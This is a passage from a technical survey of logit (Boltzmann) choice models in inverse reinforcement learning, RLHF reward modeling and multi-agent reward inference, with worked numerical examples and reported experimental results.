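In Ramachandran and Amir's model, the person makes errors now but plans as if all their later choices will be optimal. *Exploring Hierarchy-Aware Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Cundy and Filan, 2018) compares this with a self-consistent version, in which the person allows for their own future errors. This version is the same calculation as McKelvey and Palfrey's agent QRE with a single player. *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy* (Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey, 2010) adds the entropy bonus by replacing the maximum in the standard planning algorithm with log Σ exp. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022) called this approach the most popular formulation of IRL at the time.

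The differences affect what an observer infers. Suppose the person allows for noise in their own later choice and therefore chooses A 57 percent of the time. The observer sees only this first choice and knows that λ is 1, that A pays 1 and that the worse option after B pays 0. The observer wants to infer what the better option after B pays, which is actually 1. An observer who assumes that later choices are optimal infers 0.73, and one who assumes an entropy bonus infers 0.07.

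The bonus makes sense if the noise consists of private payoff shocks that the person will see before making the second choice. The person can then pick whichever option looks better, and with Gumbel shocks the expected gain from doing so is exactly the entropy term, up to a constant. The economist John Rust used this reasoning in a 1987 model of when a bus company replaces its engines, so the third version also predates QRE. Pitis notes that economists had it decades before reinforcement learning researchers did. If the noise consists of mistakes, the bonus is harder to justify, because more chances to err don't benefit the person.

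Without chance events, the entropy version amounts to applying the logit rule once to complete paths. Ziebart and colleagues defended this in 2008 with an example of three equally good routes between two places. A driver can take route 3 at once or take a road that later forks into routes 1 and 2. Choosing among complete paths gives each route a probability of one third. Applying the logit rule at each junction, valuing each road as if later choices will be optimal, gives route 3 one half and the others one quarter each. This split changes on the return trip because the junctions come in a different order. They also objected that the junction-by-junction rule may not make the best route the most probable.

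On about 7,400 trips by Pittsburgh taxi drivers, the most likely route under the path-based rule overlapped with the actual route for 78.8 percent of its distance on average, compared with 77.3 percent for the junction-based rule. The difference was statistically significant but small.

The equivalence fails when outcomes depend on chance. The 2008 method weights an action by the average of exp(reward) over everything that might follow. If a person with λ = 1 can choose between a sure 2 and an even gamble between 0 and 4, the method predicts that they will gamble 79 percent of the time, as if they could partly choose how the gamble turns out. The 2010 version takes the ordinary average over chance events and applies the entropy bonus only to the person's own choices, so it predicts 50 percent.

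### From comparisons to a reward model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) applies the rule to judgments instead of actions. Annotators see two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. Developers use these choices to train a reward model, which gives every answer a numerical score, and then train a language model to produce answers that score highly. Under the Bradley–Terry model, an annotator picks the first answer with probability σ(r₁ − r₂), where r₁ and r₂ are the two answers' scores, which already include the factor λ, and σ is the logistic function.

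The training loss follows by maximum likelihood. The probability of a whole set of independent judgments is the product of their individual probabilities. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, and changing the sign turns maximization into minimization:

$$L = -\sum \log \sigma\big(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)\big)$$

Here x is the prompt, y_w the answer that the annotator preferred and y_l the other one. For each judgment, gradient descent on the loss raises the preferred answer's score relative to the other's in proportion to 1 − σ(d), where d is the preferred answer's score minus the other's. This factor is 0.5 when the scores are equal and 0.05 when d is 3. If annotators prefer one answer 75 percent of the time, the loss is lowest when that answer's score is higher by log 3, or 1.1. If they all agree, the loss keeps falling as the gap grows, so no finite gap minimizes it.

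Under Bradley–Terry, odds multiply along a chain. If a beats b and b beats c, each 75 percent of the time, both odds are 3 to 1, so the odds of a over c are 9 to 1 and a must beat c 90 percent of the time. The model rules out cycles, in which a usually beats b, b usually beats c and c usually beats a.

Data on a single pair cannot test any of this, since any split between two answers fits some gap in scores. Pitis notes that IIA rules nothing out when there are only two options, so it does not justify the logistic curve here either. The multiplication of odds is therefore an extra assumption about annotators. Distinguishing the logistic curve from its closest alternative, the probit curve, would take a lot of data, because probit predicts 91 percent where logistic predicts 90.

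The logit rule appears again in the second stage of training. Developers usually penalize the language model for moving away from its starting point, as measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence. Ideally, the trained model gives each answer its original probability times exp(λr), rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one, where 1/λ is the weight of the penalty. Developers choose this λ, whereas the λ absorbed into the scores describes the annotators.

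### Near-duplicate options

IIA fails when some options are copies of others. The economist Gerard Debreu raised this objection to Luce in 1960. In the standard example, a traveler is choosing between a car and a red bus when a blue bus, identical except for color, becomes available. Pitis gives a version for language models. Suppose a model chooses among eleven equally good answers, ten of which paraphrase each other. There are only two distinct answers, but the logit rule gives the ten paraphrases a combined probability of 91 percent and the remaining answer 9 percent.

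The usual remedy is McFadden's 1978 nested logit model, in which the person first chooses a group of similar options and then an option within it, with a separate precision for each step. If the precisions are equal, the model reduces to the ordinary logit rule, and the odds are ten to one for the paraphrases. If precision within the group is twice the precision between groups, the odds fall to √10, about 3.2 to one, and the distinct answer has a 24 percent chance of being chosen. As that ratio grows, the odds approach one to one. But the modeler has to decide which options belong together, and the model adds at least one parameter.

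Bobu and colleagues avoid fixed groups. Their LESS model divides each path's weight by a measure of how many similar paths there are. In an online experiment, participants chose a route around an obstacle. When there was one good route on each side, 47.5 percent went left. Other participants saw two more good routes on the right. The Boltzmann model predicted that 23 percent of this second group would go left, LESS predicted 47.5 percent, and 41 percent did. The result differed significantly from the Boltzmann prediction but not from the LESS prediction, although with only 37 people the test could not have detected a modest error in LESS.

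The result also weakens the case for assigning each of three taxi routes a probability of one third. If routes 1 and 2 share most of their length, a driver may well treat them as one option, and the 50/25/25 percent split that Ziebart and colleagues criticized could be more accurate.

In IRL, an observer who uses the Boltzmann model learns too little from a demonstrated path with many similar alternatives and too much from an isolated one. Bobu and colleagues tested this with 12 people who guided a robot arm carrying a coffee mug. Computing the Boltzmann probabilities requires a sample of alternative paths. In the task of keeping the mug away from a laptop, inferences from a single demonstration varied less between samples of 10 to 100 paths under LESS than under Boltzmann. When they pooled all 12 demonstrations, inferences varied more under LESS. They could not measure accuracy because nobody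 knew the participants' true rewards.

In RLHF, annotators see only two answers at a time, so duplicates cannot split their choices. Duplicates become a problem again when the learned scores are used to rank a larger set. Pitis cites a 2023 result by Wanqiao Xu and colleagues that reward models trained under Bradley–Terry systematically misrank answers when many of the candidates are near-duplicates from one category. As of 2026, Pitis knew of no RLHF method that used nested logit.

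### Biases that do not average out

Under the logit rule, people choose the better of two options more often than the worse one, so enough observations reveal which option they value more. But a bias can make people choose the worse option more often, and an observer who assumes the logit rule will then become more confident in the wrong answer as the data grows.

Skalse and Abate (2025), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, study a well-documented example. Most IRL methods assume exponential discounting, in which each step of delay shrinks a reward by the same factor. Human choices fit hyperbolic discounting better, in which a reward t steps away gets a weight such as 1/(1 + t). Suppose buying a gym membership has a reward of −1, exercising one step later has a reward of −16, and the benefit one step after that has a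 reward of 30. Before buying, a person using these weights values the plan at −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, so they buy the membership. Once they have it, they value exercising at −16 + 30/2 = −1, so they go home.

An observer who assumes exponential discounting will judge paying the fee and then going home to be worse than going home at once. If the observer also assumes a high λ, they must conclude that the person enjoys paying the fee. If they assume a low λ, they will see the purchase as a mistake, even though the person makes it every time.

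Skalse and Abate proved that when people discount non-exponentially, even unlimited observations and the right model of discounting generally don't provide enough information about the reward to identify the correct optimal policy. They conclude that IRL alone can be insufficient to capture such a person's preferences.

Mental shortcuts cause similar problems. Cundy and Filan simulated a taxi driver who plans with familiar routines, such as driving to a well-known spot and continuing from there, and tried to infer which streets the driver liked. Standard Bayesian IRL failed because it treated the detours as evidence of preference, while their method, which allows for routines, remained accurate. The test favored their method because the simulated driver followed its assumptions. But the method also predicted goals much better than standard Bayesian IRL in records of people playing Wikispeedia,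 a game in which players try to reach a target Wikipedia article by clicking links. It can require a lot of computation, because the number of possible combinations of routines can grow exponentially.

The inference can still work when choices depart from the logit rule. Ramachandran and Amir tested their method on two kinds of simulated agents that did not follow the rule. One had learned a nearly optimal policy by trial and error, and the other looked only a limited number of steps ahead. The method recovered their rewards substantially better than an earlier algorithm by Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell. However, these agents were close to optimal, so the test provides little evidence about biases as strong as the one in the gym example.

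### Goals and irrationality

Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann argued that behavior alone cannot separate people's goals from their biases. Someone who always turns left may want what is on the left and pursue it perfectly, want what is on the right and always do the opposite of what would get it, or want nothing in particular and turn left out of habit. All three explanations predict every action equally well.

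In the logit rule, reversing the sign of every payoff and of λ leaves λu unchanged, so choices alone can't show whether a person tends to choose what they like or what they dislike. Researchers exclude the second case by assuming that λ is positive. This assumption about people is reasonable, but it doesn't come from the data.

Milder versions of the problem arise in practice. Baker and colleagues describe a woman who walks down a street, stops, turns and runs the other way. In a model that gives her one fixed goal, only a low λ can account for this. But she may have changed her mind, or had an errand to run on the way. In their experiments, models that allowed changes of goal or intermediate goals matched people's judgments better than the fixed-goal model. Human observers evidently resolve the ambiguity with prior knowledge of the goals people tend to have.

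Outside information can also help. In a laboratory game, the experimenter sets the payoffs and so can infer the subjects' errors from their choices. Using those errors to interpret behavior elsewhere requires assuming that people err in the same way there, which is doubtful because estimates of λ vary across experiments.

### Differing values read as noise

When RLHF developers pool judgments from many annotators, disagreement between annotators can also look like error. Suppose 75 percent of annotators always prefer a concise answer and 25 percent always prefer a thorough one. Bradley–Terry fits a reward gap of 1.1, as if every annotator preferred the concise answer but chose the thorough one by mistake a quarter of the time. The language model then learns to favor concise answers for everybody, and the minority's consistent preference is treated as error. IRL has the same problem when it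 pools data from several people. Ziebart and colleagues fitted one set of route preferences to 25 taxi drivers, so any differences in taste between the drivers had to appear as noise.

With a third answer, the disagreement can show up in the comparison data. Suppose the majority rank the answers a, b, c and the minority rank them c, b, a. Then a beats b 75 percent of the time, and b beats c 75 percent of the time. From these two rates, Bradley–Terry implies that a beats c 90 percent of the time, but the actual rate is also 75 percent. With equally many comparisons of each pair, the best-fitting scores predict 68, 68 and 82 percent, which is wrong for every pair. Three equal groups with the rankings a, b, c; b, c, a; and c, a, b produce a cycle, in which a beats b, b beats c, and c beats a, each two thirds of the time. The best Bradley–Terry fit then gives all three answers the same score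 and predicts even odds, although no annotator made an error.

Voting theorists have long studied such cycles, and Kenneth Arrow proved that no method of combining rankings meets a short list of reasonable conditions. Pitis cites 2025 work by Roberto-Rafael Maura-Rivero and colleagues on how similar impossibilities arise when RLHF aggregates different annotators' preferences. Better models of individual error would not remove these impossibilities. Developers can at least measure how much of the apparent noise is disagreement by recording who made each judgment and asking the same people again. Annotators who disagree because their values differ will repeat their answers, whereas random error would sometimes reverse them.

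## Inferring the rewards of several interacting agents

In a game, the payoff of an action depends on what the other players do, so an observer can misread one player's choices by ignoring everyone else's. In the matching pennies game with a prize of 10, at λ = 1, Row chooses Top 89 percent of the time and Column chooses Right 69 percent of the time. An observer who treats Row as a lone Boltzmann chooser infers that Top is worth log(0.894/0.106) = 2.13 more than Bottom. This is correct while Column's behavior stays the same. If Column's payoffs change and Column starts choosing Right 95 percent of the time, Top becomes worth 0.5 less than Bottom. Row's logit response is then to choose Top only 38 percent of the time, but the observer still predicts 89 percent.

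### What choices reveal about payoffs

To avoid this error, the observer needs separate payoffs for each thing Column might do. Let a be Row's gain from choosing Top over Bottom when Column plays Left, and b the same gain when Column plays Right. The observed frequencies give one equation:

$$0.313\,a + 0.687\,b = 2.13/\lambda$$

At λ = 1, infinitely many pairs of a and b satisfy this equation, including the true values, a = 9 and b = −1, and the lone-chooser answer, a = b = 2.13. More rounds of the same game make the coefficients more precise but never add a second equation.

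A second game can add another equation if Row's payoffs stay the same and Column behaves differently. If an experimenter triples Column's payoffs, the equilibrium moves to 80 percent Right and 73 percent Top, which gives 0.2a + 0.8b = 1/λ. The two equations imply that λa = 9 and λb = −1. In practice the estimates are rough, because Column's behavior differs only modestly between the two games. Even with 1,000 rounds of each game, the standard error of λa is about 1.5.

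Players in a QRE have correct beliefs, so the observer can use Column's observed frequencies as Row's expectations and infer the rewards without solving for an equilibrium. The observer does have to solve for one to predict play in a third game, because nobody has seen Column's choices there yet.

Even the single equation depends on the logit rule. Haile and colleagues' result implies that if the payoff shocks can take any form, choices in one game may reveal nothing about payoffs. Assuming perfect play instead would not rule out payoffs that are all zero, since any behavior is then a Nash equilibrium, as Goktas, Greenwald and colleagues (2025) point out in *Efficient Inverse Multiagent Learning*. Under the logit rule, players whose payoffs are all zero would choose all their actions equally often, so uneven choices rule out such payoffs.

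Rewards are easier to infer in zero-sum games, where one player's gain is the other's loss, because both players' choices carry information about the same payoffs. If the players have m and n actions, the logit conditions supply m + n − 2 equations. With ten actions each, that makes 18 equations, far too few to determine 100 payoffs. Liao, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding Rewards in Competitive Games*, therefore assume that each payoff is a weighted sum of known features. They prove that the weights have a unique solution exactly when there are as many independent equations as weights. Their method counts how often each player chose each action, inserts the frequencies into the equations and solves for the weights by least squares. When there are too few equations, it returns a set of possible solutions consistent with the data.

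This method requires the observer to know λ. Virk, Amaglobeli and Syed (2025), in *Blind Inverse Game Theory*, dropped that requirement and instead fixed the length of the vector of weights. They tested both approaches on 10,000 rounds of simulated zero-sum games in which the true λ was 0.5 and the true weight vector had length 1:

| What the observer assumes | Average error in the weights |
|---|---|
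| λ = 0.5 (correct) | 0.14 |
| λ = 1 | 0.50 |
| λ = 0.25 | 1.04 |
| λ unknown, length of the vector known | 0.12 |

Assuming twice the true λ halves every weight, which alone produces an error of 0.5, while assuming half the true λ doubles every weight and produces an error of 1. Nearly all the error is therefore in the overall scale, and the relative importance of the features is preserved. The "blind" method also depends on outside knowledge, since it needs a known length instead of a known λ. When Virk and colleagues gave it the wrong length, it still recovered the relative weights, but its estimate of λ was wrong by the corresponding factor.

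### Games that unfold over time

In a Markov game, several agents act at once in each situation, and their joint action determines each agent's reward and the probabilities of the next situation. In the logit QRE of such a game, each agent applies the logit rule to its expected returns, given all the agents' policies. The policies must therefore be found by solving a system of equations, and fitting rewards by maximum likelihood would mean solving that system again for every candidate set of rewards.

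Yu, Song and Ermon (2019), in *Multi-Agent Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, replaced it with logistic stochastic best response equilibrium (LSBRE). If agents take turns revising their actions, and each revision follows the logit rule given what the others are currently doing, then after many rounds the frequencies of the joint actions settle into one distribution, the LSBRE, whatever the starting point. For a game with several stages, the construction starts at the last stage and works backwards, with an entropy bonus for later choices.

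LSBRE and logit QRE can give very different predictions. In a logit QRE, Row responds to Column's mixed strategy, while in an LSBRE Row responds to Column's current action. In the LSBRE of matching pennies at λ = 1, Row almost always plays Top against Left but only 27 percent of the time against Right. Row's long-run frequency of Top is 60 percent, compared with 89 percent in the logit QRE. An observer who infers payoffs using the wrong concept will misjudge them even with the right λ.

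The joint distribution still has no convenient formula, so Yu and colleagues maximize a pseudolikelihood. For each observed joint action, they multiply together each agent's probability of choosing its own action given what the others did. Each factor is an ordinary logit choice probability, so the problem splits into one problem per agent. They prove that if the demonstrations come from an LSBRE, then as the data grows, this gives the same rewards as maximizing the full likelihood.

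One obstacle remains, because the logit formula has a denominator that covers every possible course of play. Adversarial training avoids computing it. For each agent, the algorithm trains an imitation policy q and a discriminator D, which estimates the probability that an action came from the demonstrator and not from the imitator:

$$D = \frac{\exp(f)}{\exp(f) + q}$$

The discriminator adjusts the function f to tell the two apart. The imitator's reward is log D − log(1 − D), which simplifies to f − log q, or f plus an entropy bonus. Once the imitation is perfect, the best discriminator outputs one half everywhere, so f must equal log q. Under the logit rule, an action's log probability is its value plus a term shared by all actions in that situation, so f contains the information about rewards. To separate immediate rewards from future prospects, the algorithm writes f as g(s, a) + γh(s′)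 − h(s), where s′ is the next situation and γ the discount factor, and returns g as the reward. It sets λ to 1 for every agent.

Yu and colleagues used only simulated demonstrators, which they had trained on known rewards. The algorithm was given 200 episodes of 50 steps each. In one task three agents had to reach three landmarks, and in another a speaker had to guide a listener to the right one. The comparison method, MA-GAIL, imitates behavior without recovering rewards.

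| Average return | Landmarks | Speaker and listener |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrators | −43.2 | −12.71 |
| Multi-agent adversarial IRL | −47.5 | −12.73 |
| MA-GAIL | −52.8 | −12.81 |
| Random play | −391.3 | −125.8 |

The new method came closer to the demonstrators in the first task, but the trained methods differed negligibly in the second. In a competitive task, where an adversary tried to keep an agent from its target, the learned rewards had an average correlation of 0.69 with the true ones, compared with 0.45 for the signal from MA-GAIL's discriminator. A correlation of 0.69 leaves about half the variance unexplained. Correlation also does not depend on the scale of the rewards, so the test could not detect errors caused by a wrong λ.

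### Regret constraints and differentiable solvers

An earlier method does not use λ. In *Computational Rationalization*, Waugh, Ziebart and Bagnell (2011) start from regret, the amount a player could gain by switching from one action to another. They assume that payoffs are weighted sums of known features with unknown weights, so they require the predicted behavior to have no more regret than the observed behavior under every possible set of weights. Among the joint distributions that meet this requirement, they choose the one with the highest entropy. They call the constraints inverse correlated equilibrium because the constraints, unlike logit QRE, allow the players' actions to be correlated.

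They tested the method on a simulated rush hour in which seven drivers each chose among four routes, giving 16,384 possible outcomes. It came close to its best accuracy after 16 observations, while counting how often each outcome occurred became more accurate only after about 10,000. With limited data, the method also outperformed single-agent maximum entropy IRL fitted to each driver separately.

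Waugh and colleagues then directly tested whether the learned payoffs carry over to a new game. After they added a highway, their method's prediction error (log-loss) was 3.09, compared with 4.18 for a logistic model of the outcomes, about 6.8 for uniform guessing and about 2.7 for the true distribution. It also did better when they added a driver, made fuel more important or put roadworks on the main road. But the simulated drivers were built to play a correlated equilibrium, which suited the method.

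Chun Kai Ling, Fei Fang and Zico Kolter (2018), in *What Game Are We Playing?*, used the logit QRE and made its solver differentiable. For a two-player zero-sum game, their program computes the equilibrium for the current payoff estimates and compares it with the observed actions. It then calculates how a small change in each payoff would move the equilibrium, and uses gradient descent to adjust the payoffs so that the equilibrium fits the actions better. The payoffs can also come from a neural network that takes the circumstances of the game as input.

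The derivative comes from differentiating the equilibrium equations, so it includes the players' reactions to each other. In the matching pennies game at λ = 1, raising Row's prize slightly above 10 would increase the probability of Top by 3.0 percentage points per unit if Column did not react. Differentiating both players' equations together gives 2.1 points, because Column responds by choosing Right more often. To get this accuracy, the program has to solve for an equilibrium at every training step, which is unnecessary with the pseudolikelihood.

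### Drivers at intersections and on highways

Traffic is a natural application because drivers respond to each other and nobody can observe their payoffs. Aguirre Salazar, Moatemri and Tatarenko (2026), in *Inverse Learning in 2 × 2 Games*, used only simulated data and modeled two cars that can each go or wait at an intersection without signals. One of their methods fits a correlated equilibrium by maximum likelihood. Another assumes that each driver keeps responding to the other's last action by the logit rule, and fits the long-run frequencies. They chose this method over QRE partly because a QRE is hard to find in general, although a simple numerical search is enough in a game this small.

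Each method did well on data that matched its assumptions. On 2,000 observations generated from a correlated equilibrium, the average error in the payoff weights was 0.017 for the correlated method and 0.043 for the logit method. When the simulated drivers acted without coordination, the correlated method no longer fit well, and the logit method predicted 72.6 percent of actions correctly.

In that last test, Aguirre Salazar and colleagues estimated λ at 1.0 for one driver and 3.0 for the other. These values reproduced the frequencies of the joint actions better than setting both to 1, but did not predict more individual actions correctly. They interpret the difference in λ as a difference in rationality. However, the estimation problem as stated does not fix the scale of the payoff weights, so the second driver's higher λ may instead reflect larger payoffs.

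Pham, Tran and colleagues (2026), in *EvoQRE*, used recordings of human driving from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset and nuPlan. They estimated λ but took the rewards as given, so their work calibrates a simulator and does not infer what drivers want. Their simulated traffic fitted the recorded behavior better than a model of perfectly rational drivers did, at 2.83 bits per action compared with 3.44 (lower is better). A diffusion model without an equilibrium scored 2.87, and its difference from 2.83 is within the variation between training runs.

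Pham and colleagues estimated an average λ of 7.2, with about 9.1 for highway merging and 5.4 for left turns across oncoming traffic. These numbers are hard to interpret because they do not specify the reward function that sets the scale of λ. They also describe cautious drivers as having a high λ, aggressive drivers a medium one and distracted drivers a low one. Distraction plausibly makes choices noisier, but an aggressive driver may simply have different goals.

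Real data does not always come with known payoffs against which to check the inferred ones. Goktas and colleagues, who assume Nash equilibrium, fitted a model to prices in Spanish electricity markets and predicted them better than ARIMA, a standard forecasting method. However, a model can forecast prices well even if its inferred payoffs are wrong.

### Wrong beliefs, several equilibria and unequal precision

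Replacing a player's beliefs with the observed frequencies of the other players' choices works only if the beliefs are correct. Suppose Row in the matching pennies game expects Column to choose Right 80 percent of the time, when the actual figure is 69 percent. Row then chooses Top 73 percent of the time. An observer who knows that λ = 1 and b = −1, and who assumes that Row's beliefs are correct, will mistake Row's wrong belief for a weaker interest in the prize and infer that a is 5.4 instead of 9.

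One remedy is to infer how people reason about each other along with what they want. The review *Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bergerson, 2021) describes a method that estimates how many steps of "what will they think I will do" each person takes. Its developers tested it on simulated agents and on recordings of real drivers forced to merge. The method assumes that each person's depth of reasoning stays constant, but in the recordings it appeared to fluctuate while drivers were competing to go first. Allowing more kinds of beliefs gives the observer more ways to explain the same choices, so determining the payoffs requires more varied data.

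When a game has several equilibria, pooling data from different groups misleads an observer. In the effort game at λ = 10, people choose high effort about 2 percent of the time in one equilibrium and 99.7 percent in another. If half the groups settle on each, the pooled frequency is 51 percent, and the observer will conclude that people hardly care which effort level they choose. Having several equilibria helps if the observer analyzes the groups separately. The groups have the same payoffs but face different behavior, so they supply the two equations needed to recover λa and λb.

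When the observer cannot separate the groups, the model must specify which equilibrium occurs. Pham and colleagues suggest tracing the equilibrium from λ = 0, as McKelvey and Palfrey did. The two-player zero-sum games that Liao and colleagues study have only one logit equilibrium, so no selection is needed. LSBRE is also unique, but it mixes the outcomes instead of selecting one. In the effort game at λ = 10, it predicts that both players choose high effort about 88 percent of the time and low effort about 12 percent of the time. These frequencies could describe a population of pairs, but not a single pair that has permanently settled on low effort.

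Differences in precision are hardest to handle when the players have separate payoffs, because the observer then has to fix the scale for each player. If two people have identical payoffs but one has λ = 1 and the other λ = 3, an observer who sets λ to 1 for both will infer that the second person's payoffs are three times as large. This doesn't affect predictions of what either will do in a new game, provided their precisions stay the same. But if someone adds up the inferred rewards to decide what would be best for the group, the more consistent person's wishes will count for more. The observer could correct for this by estimating each person's λ from choices with known stakes, if that λ carries over to the game.
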